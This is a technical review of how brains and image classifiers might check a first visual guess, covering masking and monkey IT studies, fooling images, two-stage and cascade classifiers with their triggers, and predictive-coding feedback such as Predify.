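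Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, asked people to sort pictures of cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and on some trials a mask made of object fragments followed for another 100 ms. Some pictures were fairly clear. In others, soft grey blobs hid much of the object, or the contrast was a quarter of normal. The analysis covered 16 people, who completed 1,000 trials each.

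The mask lowered accuracy on the clear pictures, and more so on the degraded ones. The reported statistics imply an extra loss of 0.58 standard deviations for hidden objects and 1.43 for low-contrast ones, where the standard deviation measures how much the extra loss varied between people. The evidence for hidden objects was fairly weak (p = 0.03).

Other experiments found a similar pattern. In *Beyond core object recognition*, masks lowered people's accuracy only when something partly covered the object. The masks also made it harder to identify covered objects from magnetic signals in the brain between 185 and 237 ms. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, masks lowered accuracy in the eight hard conditions but had no clear effect in the nine easy ones, where people were right more than 90% of the time. High accuracy leaves little room for a difference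 to appear, so the result does not prove that easy images need no feedback.

Recognition of covered objects also takes longer. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* cites several studies in which neural responses that distinguish objects emerged about 50 to 100 ms later when the objects were partly covered. Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) found in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* that people can still recognise heavily covered objects that purely feedforward models have trouble with.

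Masking is an indirect way to study feedback. Its effects might instead occur because signals from the mask travel faster than those from the picture, catch up with them and suppress them, without any feedback. Wyatte and colleagues consider this unlikely because there is little neural evidence for that kind of suppression. But a mask could also impair recognition just by cutting short the processing a difficult image needs.

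### Images that monkeys solve later

Recordings from inside the brain measure the delay more directly. *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical* (Kar, Kubilius and colleagues, 2019) tested 88 people, two monkeys and AlexNet on 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and chairs. People and monkeys saw each image for 100 ms, then chose between the correct object and one other.

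The experiment measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the viewer gets better at telling objects apart. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet. On 149 "control" images, the monkeys and AlexNet scored within 0.4 of each other. People took 25 ms longer to respond to the challenge images than to the control images, and monkeys took 12 ms longer.

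Kar and colleagues recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10 ms of the recordings, they trained linear classifiers to identify the object from this activity. They defined an image's solution time as the moment when the classifiers became as accurate as the monkeys. The median solution time was 115 ms for control images and 145 ms for challenge images.

Slower input cannot explain this 30 ms delay, because IT neurons began responding to both groups of images at almost the same time. Simple visual properties explain little of it, since 24 ms remained after the researchers matched the brightness, contrast and amount of fine detail in the two groups. The delay was still 28 ms when the monkeys looked at the images without a task, so the extra processing appears to happen without a decision to look more carefully.

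The features of AlexNet, a feedforward network, predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT responses between 90 and 110 ms, but less than 20% later. In a masking experiment, the monkeys' d′ was 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images when the mask appeared after 67 ms. When it appeared after 267 ms, there was no measurable difference.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, later used a drug to silence parts of the monkeys' ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a possible source of feedback. Activity in the IT cortex then carried less information about the object after 150 ms, and the monkeys did worse on images with late solution times. This is stronger evidence than a delay because it shows that recognizing these images depends on another brain area. It does not confirm Bar's proposal, which involves a different part of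 the prefrontal cortex, or show what information the feedback carries.

### What people see in fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people could often see why a network had given a fooling image its label. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, measured this in eight experiments, most of them with about 200 people. In the first, people saw 48 of the patterns that had fooled AlexNet. Each pattern came with AlexNet's label and a random label from another pattern, and people guessed which one AlexNet had given.

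People chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most people chose it for 45 of the 48 patterns. The task became harder when the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" instead of "bagel" for a round golden blob, but people still preferred the first choice for 71% of the patterns. With all 48 labels on the screen, AlexNet's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were similar when the instructions did not mention a machine and just asked, "What is this?"

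Even images that look like static had some meaning to people. Given a label, some photographs of that category and eight of these images, people picked the matching image more often than chance for all eight labels.

AlexNet's labels for fooling images are therefore less arbitrary than they seem. The images contain some features that people also associate with the category, which fits the idea that a first stage matches features without requiring a whole object. But the experiments did not isolate the human first stage. People had unlimited time, and the analysis left out anyone whose median response took less than a second. Choosing from given labels also helped them, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people would have recognised most of the images otherwise.

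Their explanation is that people can see that something looks *like* a bagel without believing that it *is* one, just as they can see that a cloud looks like a dog. A classifier has no way to express this difference, and neither did the participants, who had to choose one of the labels offered. On this view, a classifier might make a reasonable choice of the category an image most resembles, but it lacks a step to decide whether the resemblance is good enough.

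People can also make machine-like mistakes when they see an image very briefly. Zhou and Firestone describe work by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who altered photographs so that people with limited time and options might label, for example, a distorted dog as a cat. The images appeared for 63 ms. Unlike the fooling images, they were designed for human vision, using a method that included a model of the retina. The result suggests that fast human recognition shares some weaknesses with neural networks. But a brief glimpse also provides less information, so a mistake at 63 ms does not show that a separate checking process would have corrected it.

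### Photographs that people misread at first

Ordinary photographs can also mislead at first glance. A shadow may look like part of a woman's skirt, or a crumpled cover like a cat. Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing*, collected 1,000 such photographs, mostly by having people search the web for phrases such as "confusing photos", and showed the photographs in batches of 100 or 200 to 100 people.

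On average, participants found 96% of the photographs confusing. They said they immediately recognised the correct interpretation of about 52%. Dayanandan and colleagues take this as evidence that a second process quickly corrects a wrong first impression. But someone who immediately recognises the correct interpretation may never have had the wrong one. The participants also knew that the photographs were meant to be confusing, and the study relied on their own reports rather than measuring how their interpretation changed over time.

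Many participants said they might not have noticed the confusing part without being told about it. This suggests that people often stop analysing a scene once it seems to make sense, so even people may take a second look only when they have a reason to.

Dayanandan and colleagues also explain why it can be efficient to start with one complete guess. Suppose there are n possible interpretations with probabilities p_1 to p_n, and the visual system tries them in that order until it finds the right one. The average number of attempts is

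L = 1 × p_1 + 2 × p_2 + … + n × p_n

The average number of attempts is lowest when the system tries the most likely interpretation first. For three interpretations with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 1.4 attempts in that order and 2.6 in reverse. This calculation assumes that the check is always correct. A poor check might accept a wrong first guess.

They then tested segmentation models, which outline each object in an image, and three VLMs: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. The VLMs answered yes-or-no and counting questions about the confusing part of each photograph. The table shows the range of accuracy across models for two kinds of photograph.

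| Why the first impression is wrong | Segmentation models | VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| It joins parts whose sizes do not match | 6–17% | 37–61% |
| It gives an object too many parts | 3–10% (most models) | 64–82% |

The VLMs did much better, but they still often merged separate objects whose combined outline looked like a single object. In some such photographs, all three models wrongly counted one dog. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the lower scores are poor. The models had to answer with only a word or a number, and Dayanandan and colleagues found that the models described the parts of an object better without this limit. All three models date from 2024, so the scores do not show how well current VLMs would do.

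### One process or two?

Dual-process theories, which psychologists developed largely to explain reasoning and judgement, also describe a fast guess and a slow check. In the most common version, as summarised by Salay and Czarnecki (2022) in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Type 1 thinking is fast and unconscious and always produces an answer, while Type 2 thinking is slow, conscious and sequential, and intervenes only some of the time. People are less likely to start Type 2 thinking when they feel confident in their first answer. A machine that copied this rule would not check a fooling image that it had labelled with 99% confidence.

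Psychologists disagree about whether there are two types of thinking. Critics such as David Melnikoff and John Bargh object that the properties of each type do not reliably occur together. For instance, an experienced driver can steer intentionally but with little effort. Defenders such as Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich reply that Type 2 thinking is defined by its use of working memory, and that properties such as slowness only tend to accompany it.

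A single process can also produce both fast and slow answers. In one well-supported account of quick perceptual decisions, which Salay and Czarnecki also describe, the brain gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate, so a better answer after a longer delay does not prove that a second process has taken over. Conscious control also does not always help. One explanation for why athletes "choke" under pressure is that they start to monitor movements that normally run automatically.

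The 30 ms delay in monkeys is far too short for deliberate reasoning. Recognition is slower for Mooney images, which are stark black-and-white pictures that often look meaningless until the viewer has seen the original photograph. In *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*, brain activity related to recognising them appeared after more than 500 ms, and earlier work found that people took about 1.2 seconds to report whether they recognised them. A "second stage" in human vision could therefore mean automatic feedback, the use of prior knowledge or conscious reasoning, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

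### More computation or a check?

Recurrent processing clearly exists, and the masking experiments, the delayed solutions and the effects of silencing the prefrontal cortex are good evidence that it helps with difficult images. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations* cites evidence that it also contributes when objects are in plain view.

The claim that recurrent processing *verifies* a first guess is much stronger, and none of this evidence establishes it. Kar and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, which is that recurrence gives the brain more computation. Suppose a layer receives an input x and also its own previous output h, with weights U and W and a nonlinear function f. Its first three outputs are

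h_1 = f(Ux)
h_2 = f(Ux + Wh_1)
h_3 = f(Ux + Wh_2)

A feedforward network could compute the same result with a separate layer for each step, if every layer had the same weights and received x. Recurrence lets a network compute that result with fewer layers. If each stage of the ventral stream takes 10 to 15 ms, a 30 ms delay leaves time for at least two extra steps.

Kar and colleagues found some support for this. Four deeper networks, including ResNet-50, predicted 5.8 percentage points more of the variation in late IT responses than AlexNet and two similar networks did. A small recurrent network also did better than those three. But Gupta and colleagues' searches on ResNet-50 showed that extra depth does not stop a network from being fooled.

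Feedback could reinforce a mistake. Wyatte and colleagues reproduced their masking results with a model in which higher areas strengthen the features that fit the current best guess, and those features then add support for that guess. This helps the model recognise a half-hidden key, because the feedback fills in missing evidence. But if the model's first guess about an image of static were "lion", the same feedback might strengthen that guess too.

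An account based on error signals comes closer to a check. In these models, some neurons signal the difference between what higher areas expect and what the image provides. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* interprets changes in neural activity this way. Wyatte and colleagues object that hidden or low-contrast objects match expectations poorly, so they should produce stronger responses, but recordings show weaker ones. Kar and colleagues later found that IT neurons fired 17% *more* for challenge images than for control images at around 150 ms. They suggest that this could reflect extra recurrent input, but an error signal might have the same effect.

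Neural activity that first indicates the wrong object and then switches to the right one would be better evidence for a check, as would a signal that appears specifically when a guess fails. Testing images that have no correct label would also help, because the right answer was always among the options in the experiments by Wyatte and colleagues and by Kar and colleagues. Those experiments provide evidence about how people and monkeys identify an object they can barely see, but very little about how people decide that no object is there.

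## A two-stage classifier and what its second stage can gain

A machine can check its first guess whether or not the brain does. In a two-stage classifier, a fast network proposes a label and a slower process tests it. Testing every image takes a lot of computation, so most designs include a trigger, a rule that decides which images go to the second stage. The trigger limits how much the second stage can help, because even a perfect check cannot correct a mistake on an image it never receives.

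### Hypotheses and yes-or-no queries

Salay and Czarnecki proposed a two-stage classifier for self-driving cars, which have to tell cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart. An object normaliser first turns the image into a standard description of the object, without the effects of lighting, viewpoint or partial covering. A fast classifier then compares this description with typical examples of each category and gives each label a probability.

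If confidence in this result is high, or there is no time to continue, the car uses the result as it is. Otherwise, a reasoning program considers what else the object might be and runs yes-or-no queries on the normalised image. To test "cyclist", for example, it could check for wheels and for a rider. Each query is a small classification task that a fast classifier can answer. If that answer is also doubtful, the program can reason about the query in the same way.

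Salay and Czarnecki argue that a single network could never be perfect at this task, however much data it trained on. A cyclist is someone who propels a wheeled vehicle, and cyclists can vary in appearance without limit. Flowers tied to a bicycle might confuse a network that learned what cyclists usually look like. A reasoning program could use a flower classifier to identify the flowers, then ignore them because they don't affect whether someone is a cyclist. A one-stage cyclist network would have to learn about flowers and everything else that might appear on a bicycle to do the same.

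This is a good reason to expect mistakes from a single network, but it doesn't show that the second stage would make fewer. Each query still depends on a fast classifier, which could confidently find wheels in an image of static.

*PWLR*, a recent detector, uses a simpler form of questioning. As *PWLR* (2026) describes it, the detector looks for small pieces of visual evidence that favour a proposed label y over each rival label j. If r_yj is the strength of that evidence, the label's score is its weakest result against any rival:

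A_y = min_j r_yj

The image's score is the highest A_y among the candidate labels. For example, if the evidence for "sea lion" is 2.1 against "killer whale" but only 0.3 against "dugong", the label scores 0.3. Strong evidence against most rivals is therefore not enough for a label to pass. But if all the rivals come from the classifier's own list, a fur seal may still pass as a sea lion, since it shares most of the features that distinguish sea lions from whales and dugongs.

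### Acting before the check is finished

A car sometimes has to act before the second stage has finished. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a person walking beside a bicycle, for whom the fast classifier's probabilities are 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. The top label, cyclist, is wrong. The classifier could instead output a credible set, the smallest set of labels whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. For a level of 95%, the set is cyclist and pedestrian.

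If the probabilities are calibrated, the correct label is in the set at least 95% of the time, so an action that is safe for both a cyclist and a pedestrian is safe at least that often. The car may drive more cautiously than necessary, and in some situations no action is safe for every label in the set. The guarantee also assumes that the object belongs to one of the three categories. If it is a deer, no credible set contains the correct label.

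In this design, the second stage overrides the first and must never replace a correct label with a wrong one. This is a requirement of the design, which Salay and Czarnecki did not test. They left for future work whether the second stage can refute the first accurately enough on OOD images. A classifier would need that accuracy to withdraw the label "lion" from an image of static.

### Surprise as a trigger

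*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) proposes a different trigger. A car maintains a model of its surroundings, including the position, speed and type of each nearby object, and uses it to predict its next sensor readings. If the readings are close to the prediction, the car updates the model slightly. A large difference counts as a surprise and triggers slower reasoning.

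Suppose the car is following a van on a freeway. As it gets closer, the camera's object detector mistakes a bicycle painted on the back of the van for a real one. The model predicted a van, so this detection is a surprise no matter how confident the detector is. The reasoning stage can then apply the rule that bicycles are not allowed on that freeway and keep the label "van". A trigger based on low confidence would miss this mistake if the detector was confident about the bicycle.

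However, surprise requires an expectation, and a single photograph with no history provides much less of one than a video does. The trigger also fails when the same fault affects both the prediction and what the sensors report. Jha and colleagues give the example of a driving system that is blind to red cars. Its model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and its sensors detect none until the vehicle hits one. They suggest looking for such faults over a few million miles of simulated driving.

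Their paper was purely conceptual. *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, a later paper by Bloomfield and Rushby, still presents prediction as only a "possible way" to build a trustworthy model of the surroundings.

Roy, Cobb and colleagues built a two-layer version in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022). The first layer measures how unusual an image's features are for the proposed label, and the second estimates how likely each object is, given the other objects in the scene. They tested the layers separately, so the results do not show how well the first layer would choose images for the second.

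The second layer detected objects pasted into unlikely surroundings with an AUROC of 0.980. But these objects came from known categories, so their original labels were still correct. When the network also used the surroundings to choose labels, its accuracy rose from 77% to 98% on objects in normal surroundings but fell from 69% to 30% on the misplaced ones. An unusual context can be a good reason to recheck an image, but a second stage that overruled the first because of it would violate Salay and Czarnecki's requirement.

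### What a low-confidence trigger misses

Low confidence is the simplest trigger, because the classifier has already computed its confidence. But the second stage can't correct confident errors if it receives only low-confidence images.

Consider an example with invented figures. A classifier receives 10,000 images, of which 9,500 are known, meaning they show one of its categories, and 500 are foreign, meaning they show none. It confidently labels 200 of the foreign images and has low confidence in the other 300 and in 950 of the known images. The second-stage check catches 80% of the foreign images it tests and wrongly rejects 10% of the known ones.

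The table compares three designs. Plain abstention rejects every low-confidence image without a check. The triggered check tests only the low-confidence images and accepts the rest. The last design tests every image and ignores confidence.

| Design | Foreign images accepted | Known images rejected | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain abstention | 200 | 950 | 0 |
| Triggered check | 260 | 95 | 1,250 |
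| Check on every image | 100 | 950 | 10,000 |

The triggered check accepts more foreign images than plain abstention does. Both methods accept all 200 of the confident ones, but the triggered check also accepts 60 of the 300 it tests. It can't catch any foreign image that plain abstention would have missed. Its benefit is that it accepts 855 known images that plain abstention would have rejected.

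Compared with plain abstention, checking every image halves the number of foreign images accepted and rejects the same number of known images, though different ones. The classifier had confidently labelled 855 of the 950 known images it rejects, and most of those labels were probably correct. Checking every image also requires eight times as many checks as the triggered design.

A better trigger could provide some of both benefits. The classifier's features sometimes reveal a foreign image that its confidence does not, as with the aeroplane that a dog-and-cat classifier confidently labelled a dog. Suppose a distance score flags 120 of the 200 confident foreign images, along with 430 of the 8,550 confident known ones. If the system checks these as well as the low-confidence images, it accepts 164 foreign images, rejects 138 known ones and runs 1,800 checks.

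The example overstates the value of the 855 rescued images because it ignores whether their labels are correct. An, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, found that ResNet-50 correctly classified only 33% of the ImageNet images for which its confidence was below 0.5. At that rate, only about 280 of the 855 would have correct labels, unless the check also corrected some of the wrong ones.

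### When both stages make the same mistakes

The example also assumes that the check catches foreign images equally well whether or not the classifier is confident about them. In practice, it will probably do worse when the classifier is confident, because a check that uses features similar to the classifier's may make the same mistake.

Suppose the check catches 80% of the low-confidence foreign images but only 30% of the confident ones. If every image were checked, the classifier would accept 60 + 140 = 200 foreign images and reject 950 known ones. Plain abstention gives the same numbers, so the 10,000 checks would not improve the result.

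Searches against the average of three networks found patterns that fooled all three, so using several networks does not guarantee independent mistakes. Jha and colleagues see no reason to assume that networks interpreting the same sensor's data fail independently, but they find independence more plausible for different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and radar. For a single photograph, the second stage needs another source of independence, such as different training data or evidence that the first stage did not use.

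A second stage's overall detection rate can therefore be misleading. A more useful measure is how many foreign images it catches among those the first stage labelled confidently.

### A fair comparison

A second stage should be compared with a good one-stage detector at the same rate of false rejection, which is the refusal of images the classifier could have labelled correctly. The triggered check accepts 260 foreign images and plain abstention accepts 200, but this comparison is unfair because plain abstention rejects ten times as many known images. A fair comparison would lower the confidence threshold until plain abstention rejected only 95 known images, as the triggered check does. If plain abstention then accepted more than 260 foreign images, the triggered check would be the better detector.

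Adding evidence does not always improve detection at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) compares combinations of detector scores at a false-alarm rate of 25%, among other measures, and reports that adding a score sometimes made detection worse.

The two systems should also use the same amount of computation. If the first stage costs c_1 per image, the second costs c_2, and the trigger sends a fraction ρ of images to the second stage, the average cost is

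c = c_1 + ρc_2

If the classifier uses 1 unit of computation per image and the check uses 20, running the check only when triggered, as in the example, takes an average of 1 + 0.125 × 20 = 3.5 units per image, and checking every image takes 21. The right comparison for the triggered check is therefore a larger classifier, or a group of classifiers, that uses 3.5 units per image. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra computation and not from the check.

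The test images should include noise, near-OOD images and corrupted images of known objects. Good results on noise would prove little, because a confidence threshold alone already rejects most ordinary noise with later ImageNet classifiers. Near-OOD images leave more room for improvement, and corrupted images show whether the check rejects known objects too often. Developers should set the thresholds on images that are not in the test set.

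### Cascades that save computation

Many recent two-stage systems are cascades, in which a small network labels the easy images and passes the rest to a larger one, mainly to save computation. In *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calibrate both networks and accept the small network's label if its confidence is at least as high as the large network's overall accuracy. On image classification benchmarks, this maintained or improved performance with up to 57% less computation.

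They also proved a guarantee for the labels that the small network keeps. If the threshold is τ, the average calibration error is ε, and a fraction q of images pass the threshold, the accuracy on those images is at least

τ − ε/q

If the threshold is 0.90, the calibration error is 0.03 and 60% of images pass, at least 85% of the accepted labels are correct. This guarantee requires the calibration error to be 0.03 on the images the system receives in use, and noise or unfamiliar images can make the error much larger than it is on clean ones.

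Good calibration is also not enough to make confidence a good trigger. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and assigns every image a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which images to check. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) found this problem in networks that can stop at an intermediate layer when confidence is high. On Tiny-ImageNet, networks with lower calibration error had a worse trade-off between accuracy and computation.

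Xia (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, built an earlier cascade specifically for uncertainty estimation. It sent an image to further networks only if the image's score was close to the threshold for accepting or rejecting it, where more evidence is most likely to change the decision. On ImageNet-scale data, this gave better uncertainty estimates than a larger single network for the same computation. Combining networks also improved results on OOD data more reliably than enlarging one did. This is good evidence that a second stage can be worth the extra computation. But an unfamiliar image with very high confidence would be far from the threshold, so this cascade would not send it to further networks either.

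### Triggers on corrupted images

Image corruption can disrupt the trigger for the second stage even when the second stage itself still works. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) tested a cascade in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* that passed an image from a small network to ResNet-18 if the small network's confidence was below 0.7. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 94.1% for ResNet-18 alone.

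With mild noise, ResNet-18 still classified about 84% of the images correctly and the small network about 67%, so sending the right images to ResNet-18 would have helped a lot. But confidence had become a poor guide to which images those were. Mitra and colleagues scored the trigger on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 1 means choosing perfectly, and noise lowered its score from 0.69 to about 0.35. They estimate that this lowered the cascade's accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

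On CIFAR-100, severe noise reduced both networks to below 10% accuracy, so no trigger could have helped. In a third experiment, the images deteriorated gradually over 30 frames. As they got worse, the cascade's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%, but the trigger sent a smaller share of images to ResNet-18, between 34% and 39%, down from 51%.

The paper's energy figures are less convincing. It reports a tenfold saving on CIFAR-100, although the cascade sent 79% of clean images to the large network. By the energy formula, the cascade should have used at least 79% as much energy as the large network alone.

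Confident errors are also common with satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested networks on these images under shifts that included cloud and motion blur. On average across 15 networks, 9.9% of test images were high-confidence errors that a low-confidence trigger could not catch. The average was 14% for networks first trained on satellite images and 6% for those first trained on ordinary photographs.

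One possible remedy is to train the second stage with "uncertain" as a possible answer. *CLOSER* (2026) describes a robot that searches a building for an object and checks each candidate before stopping. One version of the check answers yes or no and holds off if its confidence is below a fixed threshold. In scenes like those used to set the threshold, it correctly held off on 81.4% of candidates with too little evidence, but in the most unfamiliar scenes this rate fell to 46.8%. For a version trained to answer yes, no or uncertain, the rate fell only from 84.6% to 79.2%.

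### A second stage that questions the label

An and colleagues built a system similar to the one Salay and Czarnecki proposed, with a VLM as the second stage. ResNet-50 supplies its five most likely labels, and the VLM checks them in order by answering questions such as "Does the picture have a bathing cap?" The first label it confirms becomes the final answer. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a corrected set of labels. ResNet-50 alone scored 77.4%.

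| Second stage | Check on every image | Check on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.4% | 78.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Checking every image made the system less accurate, while checking only the doubtful ones made it more accurate, probably because a check has more errors to fix when the first stage is often wrong. In a small test on 50 images, another VLM, GPT-4V, confirmed 89.7% of ResNet-50's correct labels and rejected 66.7% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if 33 of 100 labels were correct, the check would reject about 45 wrong labels and 3 correct ones. If 95 were correct, it would reject about 3 wrong labels and 10 correct ones.

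Correcting labels therefore conflicts with catching foreign images. Running the check only on low-confidence images suits the first task, but it misses foreign images that the classifier is confident about. Catching those requires checking confident images too, and on confident images this check did more harm than good. A check with fewer false rejections would ease the conflict. The VLMs in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

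### Gains on unfamiliar images

A second stage that needs much more computation also has to outperform adding a second score from the same network, which needs little. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this two-score approach on mixtures of known and OOD images. The system accepts an image only if the network's confidence and a separate familiarity score both pass their thresholds. An accepted image counts as an error if it is OOD or misclassified.

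For an ImageNet transformer, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside confidence lowered the average error rate among accepted images from 9.8% to 7.7% when the mixture contained far-OOD images. With near-OOD images, the rate fell only from 24.1% to 22.6%. These gains are optimistic because the thresholds are the best pair for the test images, so adding a second score can never increase the error.

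A further experiment tuned the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD images for a CIFAR-100 classifier, then tested them on handwritten digits. It measured F1, which is high only if the system accepts most known images with correct labels and few others. Using two scores together gave an F1 of 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. With thresholds tuned on the digits themselves, the results were 31.9 and 30.3, so tuning on the digits raised F1 more than adding the second score did.

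Checking an object's parts may help more with near-OOD images. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its method accepted a substantially smaller share of OOD images than strong one-stage detectors did when the images differed from known categories in fine details or in how their parts fitted together. A faster version that did not explicitly extract parts was competitive but did not do as well as the full method. Some of the gain therefore depends on extra processing, and a comparison with a one-stage detector given the same computing budget would be the right test of whether looking at parts helps.

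## Checking by feedback inside the network

A second stage can also be built into the classifier, as connections from later layers back to earlier ones. The network then processes the same image several times, and each pass can revise the result of the previous one. Most such designs borrow from predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes visual information that Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard set out in 1999.

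In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it. The higher layer then adjusts its own activity to reduce the prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. This cycle repeats to find a set of activities, from the pixels up to the label, that are consistent with one another. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so it does not learn during this process.

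### One iteration, step by step

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, added this process to ordinary CNNs. An image first passes through the network in the usual way, which gives every layer a starting activity. Each iteration then updates the layers in order from the bottom. For layer n, with activity e_n, the update is

new e_n = β W e_(n−1) + λ d_n + (1 − β − λ) e_n − α ∇ε_(n−1)

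The four terms are:

- **Feedforward**, β W e_(n−1): the signal from the layer below, computed with the network's original weights W.
- **Feedback**, λ d_n: the activity that the layer above predicts for this layer.
- **Memory**, (1 − β − λ) e_n: the layer's previous activity.
- **Error correction**, α ∇ε_(n−1): a small step that improves this layer's own prediction of the layer below. ε_(n−1) is the mean squared error of that prediction, and ∇ε_(n−1) is its slope with respect to e_n.

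In their first experiments, Choksi and colleagues set β to 0.8, λ to 0.1 and α to 0.01.

Suppose that the image and both layers of a tiny network are single numbers. The image is 1. The first layer doubles it, giving an activity of 2, and the second layer halves that, giving 1. In the other direction, the second layer multiplies its activity by 1.5 to predict the first layer, and the first layer multiplies its activity by 0.4 to predict the image. The predictions are therefore 1.5 (the true activity is 2) and 0.8 (the image is 1). The slope of the image error is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.4 = −0.16. The first layer's update is:

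| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.8 × 2 | 1.6 |
| Feedback | 0.1 × 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Memory | 0.1 × 2 | 0.2 |
| Error correction | −0.01 × (−0.16) | 0.0016 |
| New activity | | 1.9516 |

The feedback lowers the first layer's activity towards 1.5, while the error correction raises it very slightly, because a higher activity would predict the image better. The second layer has nothing above it, so its λ is zero, and its activity becomes 0.8 × 0.976 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.015 = 0.996. The iteration reduces the sum of the two squared errors from 0.29 to 0.26.

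With these settings, the image influences each layer much more than the prediction does. If we ignore the tiny error correction and hold the signals from above and below constant, repeated updates would bring a layer to a weighted average of the two, with eight-ninths of the weight on the signal from below. The first layer could fall only to about 1.94, however many iterations the network ran. A larger λ would give the prediction more weight relative to the image, which could help or hurt.

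### Predify under noise

Choksi and colleagues tested the method on two networks already trained on ImageNet. They split VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNetB0 into eight. They kept the original weights fixed and trained feedback weights to reconstruct each stage's activity from the stage above, using clean images without labels. Before the first iteration, the network with feedback produces the same outputs as the original, so any later change in accuracy comes from the feedback process.

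The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise, before the first iteration and after 15.

| Noise level | VGG16, before | VGG16, after | EfficientNetB0, before | EfficientNetB0, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

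EfficientNetB0 lost accuracy on clean pictures and at the mildest noise level, although Choksi and colleagues describe a progressive improvement under noise in both networks. EfficientNetB0 improved only when the noise was strong enough to make most of its labels wrong. A system that used this feedback would therefore benefit from a way to detect heavy noise and apply the feedback only to those images.

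The gains are also small compared with the difference between the two networks. At a noise level of 0.50, feedback raised VGG16's accuracy by 3 percentage points, while replacing VGG16 with a plain EfficientNetB0 would have raised it by 22.

The feedback seems to work by moving a noisy image's representation towards that of the clean image. Choksi and colleagues passed clean and noisy copies of each photograph through the networks and compared the resulting activity. It became more similar with each iteration at every stage of both networks, although the networks had no access to the clean copy while processing the noisy one. The reconstructed pictures improved less. At the highest noise level in the table, the squared distance between the reconstruction and the clean photograph fell by 6% for VGG16 and by less than 1% for EfficientNetB0, even though EfficientNetB0 had gained more accuracy.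 So cleaner pixels are probably not the main reason the labels improved.

On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, the default settings reduced errors for several kinds of added noise, including Gaussian and shot noise. They did not improve the mean corruption error, which also covers blur, weather and digital corruptions. Choksi and colleagues then chose separate settings for each stage, using a few thousand images with Gaussian noise. This improved the mean corruption error for both networks and for a version of EfficientNetB0 that had been trained for robustness. Although the settings were chosen using only Gaussian noise, they also helped with other corruptions.

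ResNets were more difficult to tune. Feedback made them more robust when the settings were chosen for one type of noise at a time, but Choksi and colleagues struggled to find one group of settings that worked for all types.

### How much depends on tuning

A companion study, *On the role of feedback in visual processing* (Alamia, Choksi and colleagues, 2021), tuned the settings separately for every type and level of noise. With different settings at each stage, EfficientNetB0 gained over 20 percentage points of accuracy in the worst Gaussian noise and over 15 in the worst salt-and-pepper noise. ResNet-18, tested on corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, gained about 6 points on average at the worst level. When all its stages had to share the same settings, the gain was consistent but marginal.

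These are estimates of what feedback can do when someone already knows how the image is corrupted. A camera would have to identify the noise first or use a compromise setting, which would give a smaller gain. The best settings gave more weight to feedback as the noise got worse. The feedback was strongest in the early stages, where it can correct small details before later stages build on them.

Alamia and colleagues also tested whether a larger ordinary network would do as well as one with feedback. They compared a three-layer feedback network with feedforward networks that had bigger filters, more features or more layers. The feedback network was more accurate than all of them at every noise level, and removing its feedback term made it less accurate in heavy noise. But its settings had been tuned on noisy images, while the feedforward networks had been trained only on clean ones, which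 gave it an advantage unrelated to feedback.

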